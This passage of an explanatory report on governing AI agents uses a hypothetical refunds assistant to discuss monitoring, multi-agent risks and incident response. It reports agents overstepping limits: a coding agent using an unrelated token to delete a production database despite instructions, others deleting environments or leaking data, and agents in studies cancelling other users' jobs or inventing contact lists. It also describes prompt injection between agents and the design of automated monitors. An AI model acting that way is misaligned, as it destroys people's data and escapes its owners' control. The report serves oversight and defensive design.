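If the retailer's grader has a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags about 1.15% of actions in a normal week. The formula then gives (0.0115 − 0.01) ÷ 0.74, or 0.2%, which is the correct rate.

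When harm is rare, this calculation is very sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. If that rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because customers started writing longer messages, the grader would flag ten more harmless actions a week. The formula would then give 33 harmful actions instead of 20, and the retailer would start investigating a rise that hadn't happened. Zhang and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that no correction can recover the true rate when a check flags nothing at all.

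A grader's error rates also vary with the run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three model judges on web tasks. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but between 18% and 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long runs differ in other ways, but error rates measured on simple claims shouldn't be applied to disputed ones.

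Ameur and colleagues show this effect in a comparison of four simulated agents. With a single correction for all four, the estimated success rate was wrong by as much as 24.5 percentage points, and the method never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. They propose having people check a random sample of runs, with a known chance of selection for each run. The software starts with the grader's estimate for every run and, for each run a person checked, adds the person's verdict minus the grader's estimate, divided by that run's chance of selection. The average of these values is correct on average across repeated samples, even if the grader is poor, as long as the people are right. In the simulation, the largest systematic error fell below 0.3 percentage points.

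The method removes systematic error, but individual estimates still vary. In one of the paper's tests, with people checking 12% of runs, a typical estimate was off by about two percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare agents that succeed half the time, but an error of that size is ten times the retailer's rate of harm. A grader is therefore more useful to the retailer for choosing which runs people should read than for measuring harm.

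### How long a rise in harm can go unnoticed

Suppose the share of harmful actions doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, and clerks review 200 random actions a week. The retailer wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A standard approximation gives the number of reviews it needs:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.002 and 0.004, the result is about 4,000 actions, or 20 weeks of reviews.

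The retailer needs to review so many actions because very few are harmful. On average, 4,000 actions would include 8 harmful ones at the old rate and 16 at the new rate. If the retailer raised the alarm at 13, it would still miss about one in five such increases. Meanwhile, the assistant would have attempted about 400 more harmful actions than usual.

This is also the favourable case. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions, the retailer needs about 8,000 reviews. If it doesn't already know the old rate, it needs about 9,200 reviews from before the change and the same number from after it. A larger rise is much easier to find, and a tenfold rise to 2% would take only about 150 reviews, less than a week's work.

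**Risk-weighted sampling** directs reviews to the actions most likely to be harmful. Suppose 1,000 of the week's 10,000 actions show simple warning signs, such as a disputed claim, a new customer or a high score from the grading model, and these include 16 of the 20 harmful ones. The rate of harmful actions in this group is 1.6%, and detecting a doubling to 3.2% takes about 490 reviews. If clerks use 160 of their 200 weekly reviews on this group, they need about three weeks.

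The retailer should keep the other 40 reviews, which cover the 9,000 actions that look safe. If fraudsters found a trick that didn't set off any of the signs, those reviews would be the only human check on it. They would be a weak check, because if all 20 extra harmful actions fell in the safe-looking group, the clerks would wait about nine weeks on average to see the first. The retailer also has to weight the results when it estimates its overall rate. Clerks read 160 of the 1,000 risky actions, so each harmful action they find there stands for about 6, while each one they find in the safe-looking group stands for 225.

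**Sequential tests** let the retailer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The best-known one keeps a running score. For the original random sample, it would subtract 1 point for each harmless action and add about 345 for each harmful one. At 1,380 points the retailer concludes that the rate has doubled, and at −777 that it hasn't, and then starts again from zero. Four harmful actions in quick succession would raise the alarm. If the rate has doubled, the test takes roughly 2,500 reviews on average, compared with 4,000 for the fixed sample.

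| Method | Reviews to detect a doubling | Weeks | Extra harmful attempts in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of fixed size | 4,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Random sample, sequential test | about 2,500 on average | 12 to 13 | 250 |
| Risk-weighted sample of fixed size | about 490 in the risky group | 3 | 60 |
| Risk-weighted sample, sequential test | about 300 on average in the risky group | 2 | 40 |

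The last two rows depend on the invented figure of 16 in 20. If only half of the harmful actions showed signs of risk, the gain would be much smaller. The retailer can check the figure by counting how many past harmful refunds in its records showed any of the signs at the time.

Checking an ordinary test every week and stopping when it seems conclusive does not make it a sequential test, because each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 runs and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true value throughout in only 53.5% of the streams. An interval designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5%, but was wider. Its guarantee holds only if the agent stays the same and the tasks are independent of each other, so a model update means starting a new count.

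### Drift and retesting after a change

Sampling detects drift from its consequences, but the retailer can sometimes detect the cause much sooner. Software can send an alert when the responding model's version changes. It can also track what customers send, such as the share of claims that involve a dispute, the average amount and the mix of languages, without anybody judging how well the assistant handled them. If claims of a missing item rise from 5% to 9% in a week, the assistant may still be handling claims well, but its record came from a different mix of cases, so someone should read a few dozen of the new ones.

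Changes to the system or its users call for a new assessment. IMDA also lists worse performance and new legal requirements as reasons for a review.

Recorded traces make it quite easy to retest on past claims after a technical change. If the old and new versions reach the same decision on 288 of 300 claims, a clerk only has to read the other 12 to judge which version is better. Both versions could still be wrong on some of the 288, so the claims should include known frauds and past mistakes, for which the retailer already has the right answer. Retesting on old claims also can't show how the new version will handle a trick nobody has tried yet, so live sampling has to continue, preferably at a higher rate for the first few weeks.

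### How often to look

At one of Rao and colleagues' workshops, a participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Their report leaves the question open. For the retailer, the answer depends on how fast harm and evidence can each build up.

A fraudster who got past the checks could take 5,000 euros in an hour under the assistant's limits. The theft would show up immediately in the payment totals, so it makes sense to monitor those every few minutes. Wrong answers about the refund policy do less damage, and it takes a person to recognise them, so reviewing a weekly sample is enough.

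Evidence of unfair treatment builds up even more slowly. To detect that the assistant refuses 12% of claims from one group of customers and 10% from everyone else, the retailer needs about 3,000 claims from each. If 300 claims a week come from customers who write in a second language, that takes ten weeks. Software can count refusals without anyone reading the claims, but a weekly fairness report would still mostly show random variation, and people would soon ignore it.

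Monitoring can't make an action safe when harm builds up faster than evidence. A single change of bank details could send someone's money to a thief, and sampling would not reveal the problem in time. For such actions, the retailer has to rely on permissions, fixed rules and approval before the action runs.

### Cost and surveillance

If reading a trace properly takes five minutes, 200 reviews a week take about 17 hours, or nearly half of one person's job. At one cent per action, grading every action with a model might cost 100 euros a week. Storage can grow quickly because an agent's software resends the earlier conversation to the model at every step. In Greptime's example, the first request contains 1,523 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the second contains 2,841, including all of the first. Storing each message once and referring back to it avoids most of this duplication.

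These costs are modest for a retailer that pays out well over 100,000 euros in small refunds every week, but they would be hard to justify for an agent that books meeting rooms. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that organisations may skip monitoring because it is expensive, and that qualified staff are hard to find. A company with many agents should therefore reserve full traces and human review for those that move money or handle sensitive data, and record little more than error counts for the rest.

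Monitoring an agent also means monitoring people. The refunds assistant's traces include customers' complaints and how long each clerk took over every decision. A manager could use them to find out which clerks work slowly after lunch. Removing names does not fully protect people. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of activity can identify a user even when the identifier itself reveals nothing.

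The retailer should tell customers and clerks what it records and why, and limit who can open the messages. It should also log each time someone opens them, since the people who read the traces have more access to private information than the assistant ever had. It should use clerks' data to fix the approval process, and any use in discipline should require a separate decision made with the clerk's knowledge. Reading every prompt gives employees another reason to use AI services through personal accounts, where the employer has no trace of what they do. Workshop participants noted that some employees already use personal accounts this way.

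## Governing agents that work with other agents

The fraud agent has its own instructions, permissions and owner, but in the trace of the hypothetical refunds assistant it appears only as one line with a result code and a link. The assistant acted on the fraud agent's answer without any way to judge how it was reached. Limits set on each agent separately do not cover what the agents pass to each other.

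IMDA describes three simple ways to arrange several agents. Each has a different effect on who answers for the result.

| Arrangement | How the work moves | Invented refunds example | What happens to responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Each agent's output is the next agent's input | One agent reads the complaint, the next checks the order, the next drafts the refund | Each step can have a clear owner, but nobody owns the result unless the retailer names someone |
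| Supervisor | One agent calls specialists when it needs them | The assistant calls a fraud agent and a delivery agent | The supervisor's owner answers for the result, but may see only the specialists' summaries |
| Swarm | Agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other | Agents for complaints, stock and payments pass a disputed claim around | The agent in charge changes during the task, so it is easy to lose track of who answers for it |

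In all three cases, the retailer should put one named person in charge of the whole group. A swarm also needs a record of which agent currently holds each claim.

Few companies have gone far in connecting agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports on consultations with companies including insurers, banks and online marketplaces. The Gradient Institute wrote the report for Australia's industry department, which published it on 10 August. Its researchers had yet to see a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions. In a typical customer-facing system, one agent sends each query to a specialist agent along with the entire original conversation, and often only one agent is active at a time. This leaves little room for misunderstanding and is a good model for the retailer.

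### Errors and authority that grow along the chain

Suppose a refund claim passes through five agents, and each does its part correctly 98% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Of 5,000 claims a week, about 480 would contain a mistake, compared with 100 for a single agent. For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time, each agent would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

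The assumption of independence matters less here than one might expect. The chain would succeed 98% of the time if the five agents always failed on the same claims, and exactly 90% of the time if no two ever failed on the same claim. Agents that share a model probably share some weaknesses, which raises the chain's success rate but also makes them worse at catching each other's mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

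The chain can also do worse than 90%, because the 98% figure may come from tests with clean inputs, while in live use each agent receives whatever the previous one produced, including any errors. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

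When agents share files, they can come to treat one agent's error as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event, and OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. This is one anecdote, but it counts against the popular remedy of mixing models from different companies, because this group was already mixed.

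Authority can grow in a similar way. Suppose a customer asks the refunds assistant why a refund is late, and the assistant tells a payments agent, "Refund order 8841 in full." The customer never requested a new payment, but the payments agent receives the assistant's message where a user's request would normally appear. It treats the message as its instruction and, because it has permission to pay, issues the refund. This is the confused deputy problem again, with one agent using another's access. An agent that can start new agents may also gain authority by giving one permissions that it lacks itself.

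### Conflicting goals

Agents with different goals can also clash, as a support agent and a revenue agent might over refunds. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured the harm such clashes can do when each agent serves a different person. It compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served every user. The study used 77 scenarios and up to five models, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

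In one set of scenarios, researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model, while Opus 5 agents never did.

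More communication between agents did not always improve results. In a simulated clinic where the agents shared patients' notes, teams of Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients successfully in 81% of cases when they couldn't message each other and about 70% when they could.

Clear priorities helped much more. When users competed to get software changes finished before a deadline, teams of Claude agents delivered about 80% of the best possible value, and a single agent delivered just over 90%. The researchers then gave every agent the manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that dropped the least important change. These teams delivered 97%, though this test had only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead, as long as they had the order of priority. The retailer's heads of refunds and finance should agree on an order of priority before their agents interact,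 because otherwise the outcome may depend on which agent acts first.

### A breach that no single agent commits

In the bank example from Kaptein and colleagues, a legal barrier separates the advisory agent from the trading agent. With some invented details, the breach could happen like this:

1. The advisory agent reads a file about a client's secret plan to buy a listed company. It has permission to read the file.
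2. To help price the offer, it asks the trading agent how a large purchase would move that company's shares. It has permission to ask the trading agent questions.
3. The trading agent, which has never opened the deal file, looks up the bank's own trading positions and replies. It has permission to do both.

The question may have revealed to the trading side that a bid is coming. The reply has also given trading information to an agent that holds the deal file. A reviewer who read either agent's log alone would find only permitted actions.

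Banning all contact between the bank's two agents would block many harmless exchanges. Kaptein and colleagues propose a shared record of which agents have read which side's data. Once the advisory agent opens the deal file, the policy engine marks the agent as belonging to the advisory side. If the agent then tries to delegate to the trading agent, the engine finds the mark and blocks the request. The same request from an agent that had not read the file would go through.

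The retailer has a smaller version of this problem. Its fraud agent is allowed to read many customers' records, and its assistant is allowed to talk to Anna. If the fraud agent replies that Anna's address matches two accounts in her neighbour's name, and the assistant repeats this to explain a delay, the two agents have together disclosed the neighbour's data. Limiting the fraud agent's reply to a fixed result code avoids this because the code cannot include a name.

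### Whether several agents do more harm than one

IMDA's version 1.5, from May 2026, added a list of multi-agent risks, including agent sprawl, agents that misunderstand each other, conflicting goals, collusion, and behaviour that nobody could predict from testing each agent alone. It also made system complexity a factor in risk assessment. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

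*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of rule-breaking by single agents and teams. The researchers wrote 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and online shopping, with versions for one agent and for a team. The requests were harmless, but each task came with tools and records that were off limits. Hidden logs captured every tool call, record and message, and the researchers scored each run after it ended. A score of 1 means no violations, and serious violations count for more.

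| Measure | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: kept to permitted tools | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Liu and colleagues: kept to permitted records | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Liu and colleagues: shared only permitted information with other agents | Not applicable | 0.58 |
| Paliskara and colleagues: share of best possible value, computing budget, Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Paliskara and colleagues: urgent patients booked when facts arrived in pieces, GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |

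In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents usually wrote to the right agent but shared too much information. In the team runs, more than half of the agents on an average task committed at least one violation, so removing one bad agent would not have solved the problem. Online shopping tasks were among the most prone to leaks between agents.

Part of the gap probably comes from how teams are designed rather than from worse behaviour. Each role in a team has limits that a lone agent doesn't have and so can't break. A team also takes more actions, which gives it more chances to break a rule, and Liu and colleagues found that violations rose with the number of actions. The figures are scores rather than shares of runs, so 0.64 does not mean that 36% of runs went wrong. Paliskara and colleagues measured the quality of a group's work, not whether anyone broke a rule.

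*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested whether agents would accept forged versions of 180 facts in documents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, accepted 22 when it worked alone. When a stronger agent delegated the reading to Haiku, the system accepted 20. Agents that read the documents themselves instead of delegating to Haiku made two harmful revisions in 1,080 trials. Delegation therefore gave the strong agent roughly the weak one's error rate. A company that sends routine reading to a cheaper model should test the system with that model in it.

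Two other studies found that teams behaved worse than single agents. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), simulated consultancies and software teams scored higher on business goals but lower on ethics than single agents given the same tasks. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only part of the difference. Agents in a team also improved on each other's proposals, including the unethical ones. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and found that a model completed harmful tasks more often inside a multi-agent framework than alone.

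Teams of agents are not always less safe than single agents. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) tested harmful requests on single agents, teams with a central planner and teams without one. Centrally planned teams did worse than single agents on several benchmarks. But on one set of web tasks, a team without a central planner carried out 17.6% of the harmful requests, fewer than the single agent did. The study suggests this was because each agent had the full context and could refuse. Results also varied widely between teams with the same basic structure.

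Most of these studies show more harm from several agents than from one on the same work, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the agents work together. None of the rates would transfer to a retailer whose database refuses forbidden requests. Adding an agent doesn't seem to make a system safer by itself. The retailer needs a specific reason for each agent it adds, such as keeping payment rights away from the agent that reads strangers' complaints.

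### Controls at each hand-off

First, the original request should accompany any delegated task. When the refunds assistant delegates, the retailer's software should attach the customer's own words, the order number and the limits on the task, none of which the assistant should be able to edit. The payments agent would then receive "Why is my refund late?" alongside the instruction to pay, and a check could compare the two.

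A form with fixed fields works better than a paragraph for passing requests between agents. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical travel assistant that gives a booking agent an accurate but incomplete request. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be visibly empty, and the booking agent would stop and ask. But a form doesn't guarantee that its contents are true, so the fraud check's result code has to come from software.

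When an agent hands off a task, it should pass on only the permissions that task needs. A payments agent may be able to refund any order, but to refund order 8841 it should receive a token that covers only that order, caps the refund at 40 euros and expires within minutes. If it delegates further, the next agent can receive at most the same permissions. Agents working on one task should also share one budget, because five agents with separate caps of 50 euros could pay out 250 euros. Withdrawing a permission midway has to affect every agent that holds it, so each service should check the token again immediately before each action.

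Anthropic has built checks in both directions into Claude Code's auto mode, where the main agent can start sub-agents. Before the main agent delegates a task, an automated reviewer decides whether the user authorised it, and can refuse it. Inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised. The reviewer therefore has to judge the task while it can still tell that the task came from the main agent. The sub-agent's actions go through the same review as the main agent's.

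A second check comes when the sub-agent finishes. A task that was harmless at the start may have gone wrong because the sub-agent read a page with planted instructions. The reviewer examines everything the sub-agent did. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the result but does not withhold it.

A warning may be enough for programming, where the main agent can often look again and a developer can inspect the code. It is too weak for payments because the assistant could ignore it, so the retailer should send any flagged result to staff. The return check also comes too late to stop the sub-agent's actions, so it mainly protects the agent that receives the answer. Anthropic has not published a miss rate for the hand-off checks alone.

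Checks at every hand-off also add false alarms, which is another reason to keep chains short. Suppose a chain has five hand-offs with two checks each, and each check wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless tasks, the rate Anthropic measured for single actions. If the errors were independent, about 3.9% of harmless tasks would hit at least one false alarm across the ten checks. On 5,000 claims a week, that is nearly 200.

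The shared record of who has read what has to cover messages passed through other agents. If the bank's advisory agent first asks a research agent to phrase the question, and the research agent puts it to the trading agent, a mark on the advisory agent alone would miss the breach. Marks have to travel with messages in both directions. Kaptein and colleagues say that at least the highest sensitivity level and any barrier marks should return from a sub-agent to the agent that started it. They leave open whether a sub-agent's violation should also count against that agent.

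Their design updates the record after a step is complete, and they acknowledge that the version they use as an illustration may miss violations when many agents run at once. For a legal barrier, the engine should instead write the mark before it releases the file. A long-lived agent would eventually collect so many marks that it could no longer talk to anyone, so it is better to start a fresh copy for each deal or customer and discard it afterwards.

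To join the agents' traces, the retailer needs a shared trace number and a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. Without the separate identifiers, investigators can't tell which of 20 identical assistants sent a message. Reid and colleagues also suggest recording how each agent interpreted what it received, so the log would include the booking agent's guess about the executive. Even a complete trace may not identify a culprit in a case like the bank's, so the bank has to decide beforehand who is responsible for the two agents' interactions.

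The retailer should limit delegation between agents. If each agent can start five others and delegation can go three levels deep, one request can lead to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 extra agents, compared with five if only one level is allowed. Most refunds need only one or two specialist agents, so the retailer could allow one level and no more than three sub-agents per claim. Each sub-agent also needs its own time limit, because it may keep running after the agent that started it has stopped.

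### Agents that belong to different firms

All these controls depend on one organisation being able to see and limit every agent. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations accept common rules, and from open environments, where no common authority exists. A company can move out of singular governance without noticing. The retailer designed its assistant for human customers, but once a customer's Dot writes to it, the assistant is dealing with an agent the retailer didn't choose and can't inspect.

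Even honest firms may use the same word differently. Suppose the assistant asks a parcel carrier's agent whether Anna has returned a shirt. The carrier uses "returned" to mean that she handed a parcel in at a shop, while the retailer uses it to mean that the warehouse has scanned the parcel. The carrier's agent answers "returned", and the assistant refunds Anna for a parcel that may never arrive. Both agents followed their instructions. The contract between the two firms should define such terms, and each status should have its own code.

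When the two firms investigate, neither has the whole record. The retailer has the question, the answer and the payment, while the carrier has the scan that produced the answer. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared way to identify agents and the firms behind them, a common log that reveals tampering, and a digital signature from each firm on its own part of the record. The carrier's signature doesn't prove that the parcel reached the shop, but it stops the carrier from later presenting a different version. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only a single organisation, and that questions of trust and liability between firms remain open.

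A mistake is also much harder to reverse once another company has relied on it. In one of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a buyer mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The agent should have checked its limit again before committing. The marketplace could also require both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format and allow a cooling-off period before the sale becomes final.

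Some harms are visible only across a whole market. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors, according to research that Reid and colleagues cite. The software did not use language models, and the programs had no explicit way to communicate. Each could have learned separately that undercutting a rival was unprofitable. A station that examined its own records would have found nothing improper, so a marketplace operator or a regulator with data from all the firms needs to look for the pattern.

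Firms that work together regularly can test their agents together in a closed copy of the shared system. If a carrier refuses, for example, a retailer can build a few imitation carrier agents, including some that give wrong or ambiguous answers, but the results will depend on how closely the imitations match the carrier's real agent.

There may be no contract, shared log or joint test with a stranger's agent. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 prompt injection attempts in 72 hours. The retailer should treat a message from a customer's agent like any other outside text. If that agent reports that the parcel is back, the assistant can acknowledge the message and wait for the warehouse scan to confirm this.

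## Stopping an agent, undoing its actions and learning from incidents

The invented refunds assistant will eventually pay a refund because of a false message like that one or a badly written rule. The retailer then has to stop it, recover what it can and find out what went wrong. Someone should write down the steps beforehand, because the person on duty may be a junior clerk on a Saturday night.

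### The response, step by step

1. Someone confirms the harm from the payment service's own records, not from the assistant's account of what it did.
2. The person on duty pauses the assistant, so that it takes no new claims and changes nothing.
3. The security team revokes its credentials, including tokens that haven't expired and any other credential that appears in the trace.
4. Staff cancel queued and delegated work, such as scheduled payments, unsent emails, automatic retries and tasks that other agents are doing for it.
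5. Someone copies the trace, the instructions and the rules in force to storage that the assistant's team can't edit.
6. Finance reverses what it can and compensates for the rest.
7. The head of refunds tells the customers affected, and any firm whose own systems relied on the wrong result.
8. Engineers look for the cause, using the copied trace.
9. The owner changes the limits, tests them on the claims that went wrong, and restarts the assistant with less autonomy than before.

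The second, third and fourth steps should take minutes and need no diagnosis. A clerk who sees forty unusual payments can pause the assistant without knowing whether the cause is fraud or a software fault. Copying the trace comes before any repair because people in a hurry tend to restart systems, which can destroy the evidence.

### Why switching off the model is not enough

Switching off the model only prevents new proposals. If the assistant has queued 60 refunds for the morning, the payment service will still pay them. Scheduled jobs run without the model, and an agent that received a task an hour ago may still be working on it. The services that carry out the actions, such as the payment service, the mail server and the order database, therefore have to enforce the stop by rejecting any request made under the assistant's identity or under a permission it passed on.

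A sudden stop can also do harm. Suppose the assistant cancels an order and then refunds it. If the stop falls between the two steps, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The retailer needs an ordinary stop, in which the assistant finishes the current claim or hands it to staff, and an emergency stop, which immediately blocks every change when the next payment is likely to be harmful. Claude Code's auto mode hands over to a person after its actions are repeatedly blocked, but in unattended runs nobody is available, so Anthropic has it end the process. Ending the process is tolerable for code, which a developer can inspect the next day, but less so for a half-finished refund.

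Broad stops can also disrupt services that didn't need to be stopped. In May 2026, Google suspended several cloud accounts, including that of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Backlist's *Railway outage postmortem* (2026) reproduces the Railway chief executive's explanation that the suspension took the company's network control system offline. No AI agent was involved, but a retailer that stops its assistant by disabling an account shared with its website could take the website offline too.

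Restarting an assistant can also make it repeat an action. If the connection fails after the bank accepts a payment but before the assistant records it, the restarted assistant may pay again. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews systems that try to prevent such duplicates and finds that a local log isn't enough without support from the outside service, such as a way to recognise repeated requests. The retailer can give each approved refund its own number, reuse that number for every retry, and have the payment service pay only once for each number.

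*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent has gathered, called its context, from the changes it has made in the world. Clearing the context doesn't reverse a payment, and it can cause another mistake, as it did in one of the four incidents below.

### Four incidents

**A deleted database.** On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which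 hosted the data. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for the whole account.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway's programming interface (API) had no confirmation step or delay, although its dashboard gave people 48 hours to change their minds. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Instructions had also failed in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025).

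Detection was quick, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but recovery took much longer. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that a token made for managing domains could delete a database, which is the fault to fix. Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, but an agent's own account is poor evidence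 of why it acted.

Revoking an agent's own credentials may not cut off all its access. In this case, the token didn't belong to the agent, so it would have kept working.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and the system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters (*Amazon's cloud unit was hit by at least two outages*, The Standard). Amazon says the event was brief and extremely limited, affecting one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

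The Stack reports that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, so the missing check was a limit on the permissions the agent inherited. Amazon has since required peer review for production access. Amazon did not give a detection time in its statement, and the incident seems to have interrupted service without losing data.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, because the role made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show a person would have. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

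In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question from a company forum. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to that engineer but posted it publicly, with no approval step to stop it. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that another employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and that this gave engineers almost two hours of access to company and user data they had no permission to see.

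Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that Meta confirmed the incident. A spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled", according to an article techyes reproduced as *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (2026). A person, not the agent, changed the permissions, following the agent's advice. Meta could withdraw the access but could not undo any viewing of the data that had already happened. Restricting the agent's tools would have stopped the post, but having a second person check the access change would have been the better safeguard, since bad advice can also come from a colleague.

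The owner of an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave it a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 and permission to trade and give money away. The owner explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash) that strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent's session then crashed because of an overlong tool name, and the owner started a new one. The new session recovered the agent's habits from old messages but not its wallet balance. It bought about $300 of tokens to give to a stranger and checked the balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase and sent the stranger all of them, worth roughly $450,000.

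The owner learned of the payment when people began posting about it, and doesn't describe reversing it. By luck, trading fees from the publicity later brought the wallet above $300,000, but this didn't recover the payment. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked it even if nobody understood the crash. The owner is the only source for this account, and the dollar figure is based on a market price that selling so many tokens would probably have lowered. But the technical explanation is detailed and plausible, and the retailer can use it. Before the assistant restarts, software should give it current facts from the payment service so it doesn't have to reconstruct them from conversations.

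### Undoing and compensating

Undoing an action restores the earlier state, as when a company recovers a deleted record from a backup. Compensating for an action leaves it in place and adds another to offset it, as when a retailer that refunded too little sends the difference. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by whether they can be undone or compensated for.

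| Class | What recovery takes | Invented refunds example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Look up an order | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Change the status of a claim | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Book a courier with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
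| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Refund the wrong customer | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Email one customer's address to another | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if someone has saved the complete earlier state, whoever is undoing the action already has authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Most companies check only whether the complete earlier state was saved.

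The suggested policies are too strict without a severity score, because any message to an outsider counts as R4, so the assistant could never send a receipt by itself. The classes are also hard to assign. Sufi reviewed a sample of the pair's draft ratings with an AI assistant's help, and the resulting ratings matched only 75 of 148 drafts, while 67 were higher. An owner should therefore test whether an action can be undone instead of trusting its label.

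Restoring a backup can destroy legitimate work done since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files that an agent edited and someone else then changed. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when the edits were on the same line. The files were artificial and had one later change each, so the tests show how the damage happens but not how often. Similarly, if the assistant writes a wrong delivery address in the retailer's database, software should restore the old address only if the record still contains the one the assistant wrote.

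PocketOS had this problem on a larger scale. After Crane restored the old backup, newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe, which the rollback didn't affect, was still billing them.

Compensation works best when someone plans it in advance. Database engineers use a pattern called a saga, which splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with one that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, software runs the offsetting steps for the first three, usually in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for relying on a language model to find the offsetting action and its inputs, because the model may invent them. For payments, the retailer should write the offsetting steps as ordinary software.

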